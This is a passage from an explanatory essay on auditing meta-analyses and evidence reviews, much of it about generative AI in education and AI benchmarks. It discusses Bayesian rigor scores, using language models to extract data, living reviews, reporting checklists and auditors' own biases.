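Reviewers were better at describing their work than at analysing it. Nearly all stated a clear question, and 71% had two people independently code at least some of the studies. The share with a complete flow diagram rose from 9% in 2011–15 to 64% in 2020–23, while the share using suitable models for dependent effects rose from 9% to 25% and then fell to 17%. Pellegrini and colleagues speculate that during the pandemic, researchers who couldn't run experiments turned to meta-analysis without knowing the newer methods.

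We can't tell from these figures whether reviews of AI are worse than other reviews. O'Neill looked for wrong numbers, while Pellegrini and colleagues only recorded which methods reviewers used. A review can follow every recommended practice and still contain wrong numbers, for example because someone copied a standard error into the wrong column.

### Auditing a whole field at once

*Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (Hester, 2026) proposes a workflow for auditing many meta-analyses together. The auditor first declares which meta-analyses to include and how to group them, then converts every study's effect size and standard error to a common scale on which positive effect sizes always mean benefit. Finally, the auditor fits both an ordinary random-effects model and a robust Bayesian average of models with and without publication bias to each set of studies.

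Hester's method fits the ordinary model again instead of using the pooled estimate each paper published, so any difference between the ordinary and adjusted results comes from the adjustment. The published estimates come from different software and formulas, and comparing them with the adjusted ones would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the adjustment.

The workflow's main output is a Bayes factor that Hester calls rigor. A Bayes factor measures how much the data shift the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose the models with a real effect and no publication bias start with 25% of the probability and end with 75%. The odds go from 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, so the Bayes factor is 9. Strong evidence that a treatment does nothing can score just as well, which is an advantage over counting significant results. Unclear evidence scores badly, as does any conclusion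 that depends on assuming bias.

Hester applied this adjustment to 175 outcomes from meta-analyses on nutrition, covering topics such as caffeine, creatine, fasting and vitamin D. It often shrank the effects, and many that had looked meaningful no longer had clear support. Hester chose the meta-analyses partly because their data could be recovered, and doesn't claim they represent the field.

Despite its name, the rigor score does not measure study quality, as Hester says. If 50 classroom experiments all compared students who use a chatbot with students who get no practice at all, and journals published every one, the effects would be large and consistent, with no sign of missing studies. The score would therefore be high, although the experiments could not separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of practice. The workflow accepts the effect sizes without checking them, so someone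 still has to read the papers.

Jané (2025) objects more generally to pooling on this scale, arguing in *When Evidence Synthesis Obscures* that meta-analyses of meta-analyses compound the flaws of their sources and produce estimates with no clear meaning. Hester's approach partly avoids this problem by scoring each outcome separately, without averaging caffeine and vitamin D into one effect. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* is more open to the objection, though its main point was that a school can learn little from the average.

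### Machines as auditors

Reading the original papers is the slowest part of an audit. Checking them can take days, and journals don't pay reviewers for it. Tipton gets requests to review meta-analyses every day and can't accept them all.

Language models could make audits much faster. Macnamara (2026) discusses a test in which eight models took less than an hour combined to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies. The same work would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours, or over three years of full-time work. Accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the type of data, so an auditor would need to know it separately for each type, such as standard deviations or group sizes.

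An obvious safeguard is to have two models extract each number and send the disagreements to a person. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each gets 10% of the numbers wrong:

| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree | about 82% | 92% |
| They agree on a wrong number | at most 1% | 6% |

The models with shared errors agree more often, so they look more reliable, but they let through at least six times as many wrong numbers. Shared errors are plausible because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and an ambiguous table can mislead any reader in the same way. High agreement between models therefore doesn't replace having a person check a random sample, including numbers on which the models agreed.

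Researchers don't often provide such evidence. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a study in the Journal of Clinical Epidemiology, found that good performance was reported "but rarely with verifiable safeguards". In *Transforming evidence synthesis* (2026), Li, Mathrani and Susnjak conclude that automating a meta-analysis from end to end is still an open challenge. AutoSynthesis, the system that repeated the review of persuasion, automates most of the steps but included a study that didn't measure persuasion.

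For now, the safest use of a language model in an audit is to flag suspect effect sizes for a person to check, because a false flag wastes a few minutes, while an error the model approves may never be checked again.

### Reviews that keep changing

A living review adds new studies as they appear, which suits a subject where the technology changes faster than journals publish. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a living review of generative AI and learning mathematics. The first version, in January 2026, pooled 15 studies and found g = 0.31. The third version pooled 24 and found g = 0.40, with a credible interval from 0.14 to 0.67.

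If all the studies were weighted equally and nothing else changed, the nine new ones would need to average 0.55 to produce that rise. But the model may also have changed, since the first version's abstract describes one that accounts for "cumulative data" and the third version's describes one that accounts for "nested and cumulative data". An auditor would run the third version's model on the original 15 studies to separate the effect of the new evidence from that of any new method.

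Repeated updating also increases the chance of a false alarm. If a tool has no effect and reviewers run an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of data, there is about a 14% chance that at least one version will show a significant result. Strohmaier and colleagues use a Bayesian model and don't rely on such tests, but a journalist who quotes the most striking version is still selecting results. Anyone who cites a living review should give the version number.

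A living review can summarize studies without pooling their results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, expanded a review of generative AI in education from 20 causal studies in March to 52 now. Those 52 came from a database of 1,686 papers, as Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports, and only 10 involved American schools. The review groups the studies by how people used the AI. Students who used it for explanations or practice problems generally learned more than those who used it to complete their work, though neither use had consistently positive results. Susanna Loeb, a co-author, compared asking whether AI is good for learning to asking the same about paper, and thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis that would be useful to schools.

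### Reporting standards

An audit would be much quicker if researchers published their results in a common format. For AI evaluations, the most useful format would have one record per attempt, giving the exact model version, the date, the harness and its settings, the prompt, the output, the grader and the grader's decision. An auditor with these records, rather than only a table of final percentages, could turn a failure rate per attempt into a rate per prompt, try a second grader, or remove broken tasks without running the model again.

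Benchmark designers also need to say what they are measuring. According to tportal's *Sposobnosti AI modela su vjerojatno prenapuhane, upozorava studija*, a Croatian news report, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute examined 445 AI benchmarks and found that many had unclear definitions, or methods too opaque to compare models fairly. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models' scores on it had risen over time but dropped considerably on a new set of problems, which suggests the models had memorised some answers.

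Several checklists cover parts of this. STREAM (ChemBio) applies to safety evaluations in chemistry and biology, and TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies of language models. *Reporting AI in education research* adapted TRIPOD-LLM into 19 items and checked 220 recent papers against them. Journal articles make up 42% of those papers but under 2% of the collection from which the papers were drawn, so an overall compliance rate would mostly reflect how the auditors built their sample. Language models coded the papers, which exposes the audit to the shared errors described above.

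The better evidence on whether checklists change behaviour comes from outside AI. One item on PRISMA, the standard checklist for systematic reviews, is a flow diagram, and complete diagrams became seven times as common in Pellegrini and colleagues' collection. Another item is full search terms, but even after 2016 only 10% of reviews gave them. Only nine of the 247 reviews had registered a protocol in advance, and six of those appeared in Campbell Systematic Reviews, a journal that requires one. Researchers seem to adopt the items that editors can see at a glance or insist on.

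A completed checklist can also hide omissions. Brini and Leung ask authors who didn't do an item to say so in the paper rather than mark it "Not Applicable".

### The auditors' own choices

Auditors can mislead in the same ways as the researchers they check. Auditors often start with results that look wrong, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, so the error rates they find don't apply to the whole collection. An auditor who tries 70 combinations of analysis choices and publishes only the one that reverses the headline result is reporting as selectively as a reviewer who publishes only the one that supports it.

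Registering an audit's plan in advance helps. Pellegrini and colleagues registered theirs and list where they departed from it. For example, they had planned to give each meta-analysis a quality score but dropped the score because adding up the items would have weighted them all equally.

Even careful auditors disagree about plain facts. When two members of the team coded the same meta-analyses, they agreed on 85% of the items about the review process on average. They agreed only 53% of the time on how many effect sizes a meta-analysis contained, largely because the papers were unclear. Their article also has a small inconsistency, giving the number of reviews with available data as 15 in a table and 16 in the text.

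Most auditors of published research never see the raw data. They can show that a reported mean is impossible, but they can't confirm that a plausible one is correct. A reanalysis of METR's time horizons left one possible error untested for lack of data. Auditors' own data can also be hard to get. Lawson and colleagues, who found many undescribed control groups in studies of ChatGPT, share their data only on request.

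Researchers sometimes have information that would resolve questions about their work, so their replies are useful to an audit. Vaccaro and colleagues' answers to their reviewers are public. Wang and Fan never replied to the journal, so nobody outside their team knows how they arrived at their figure of 0.867.
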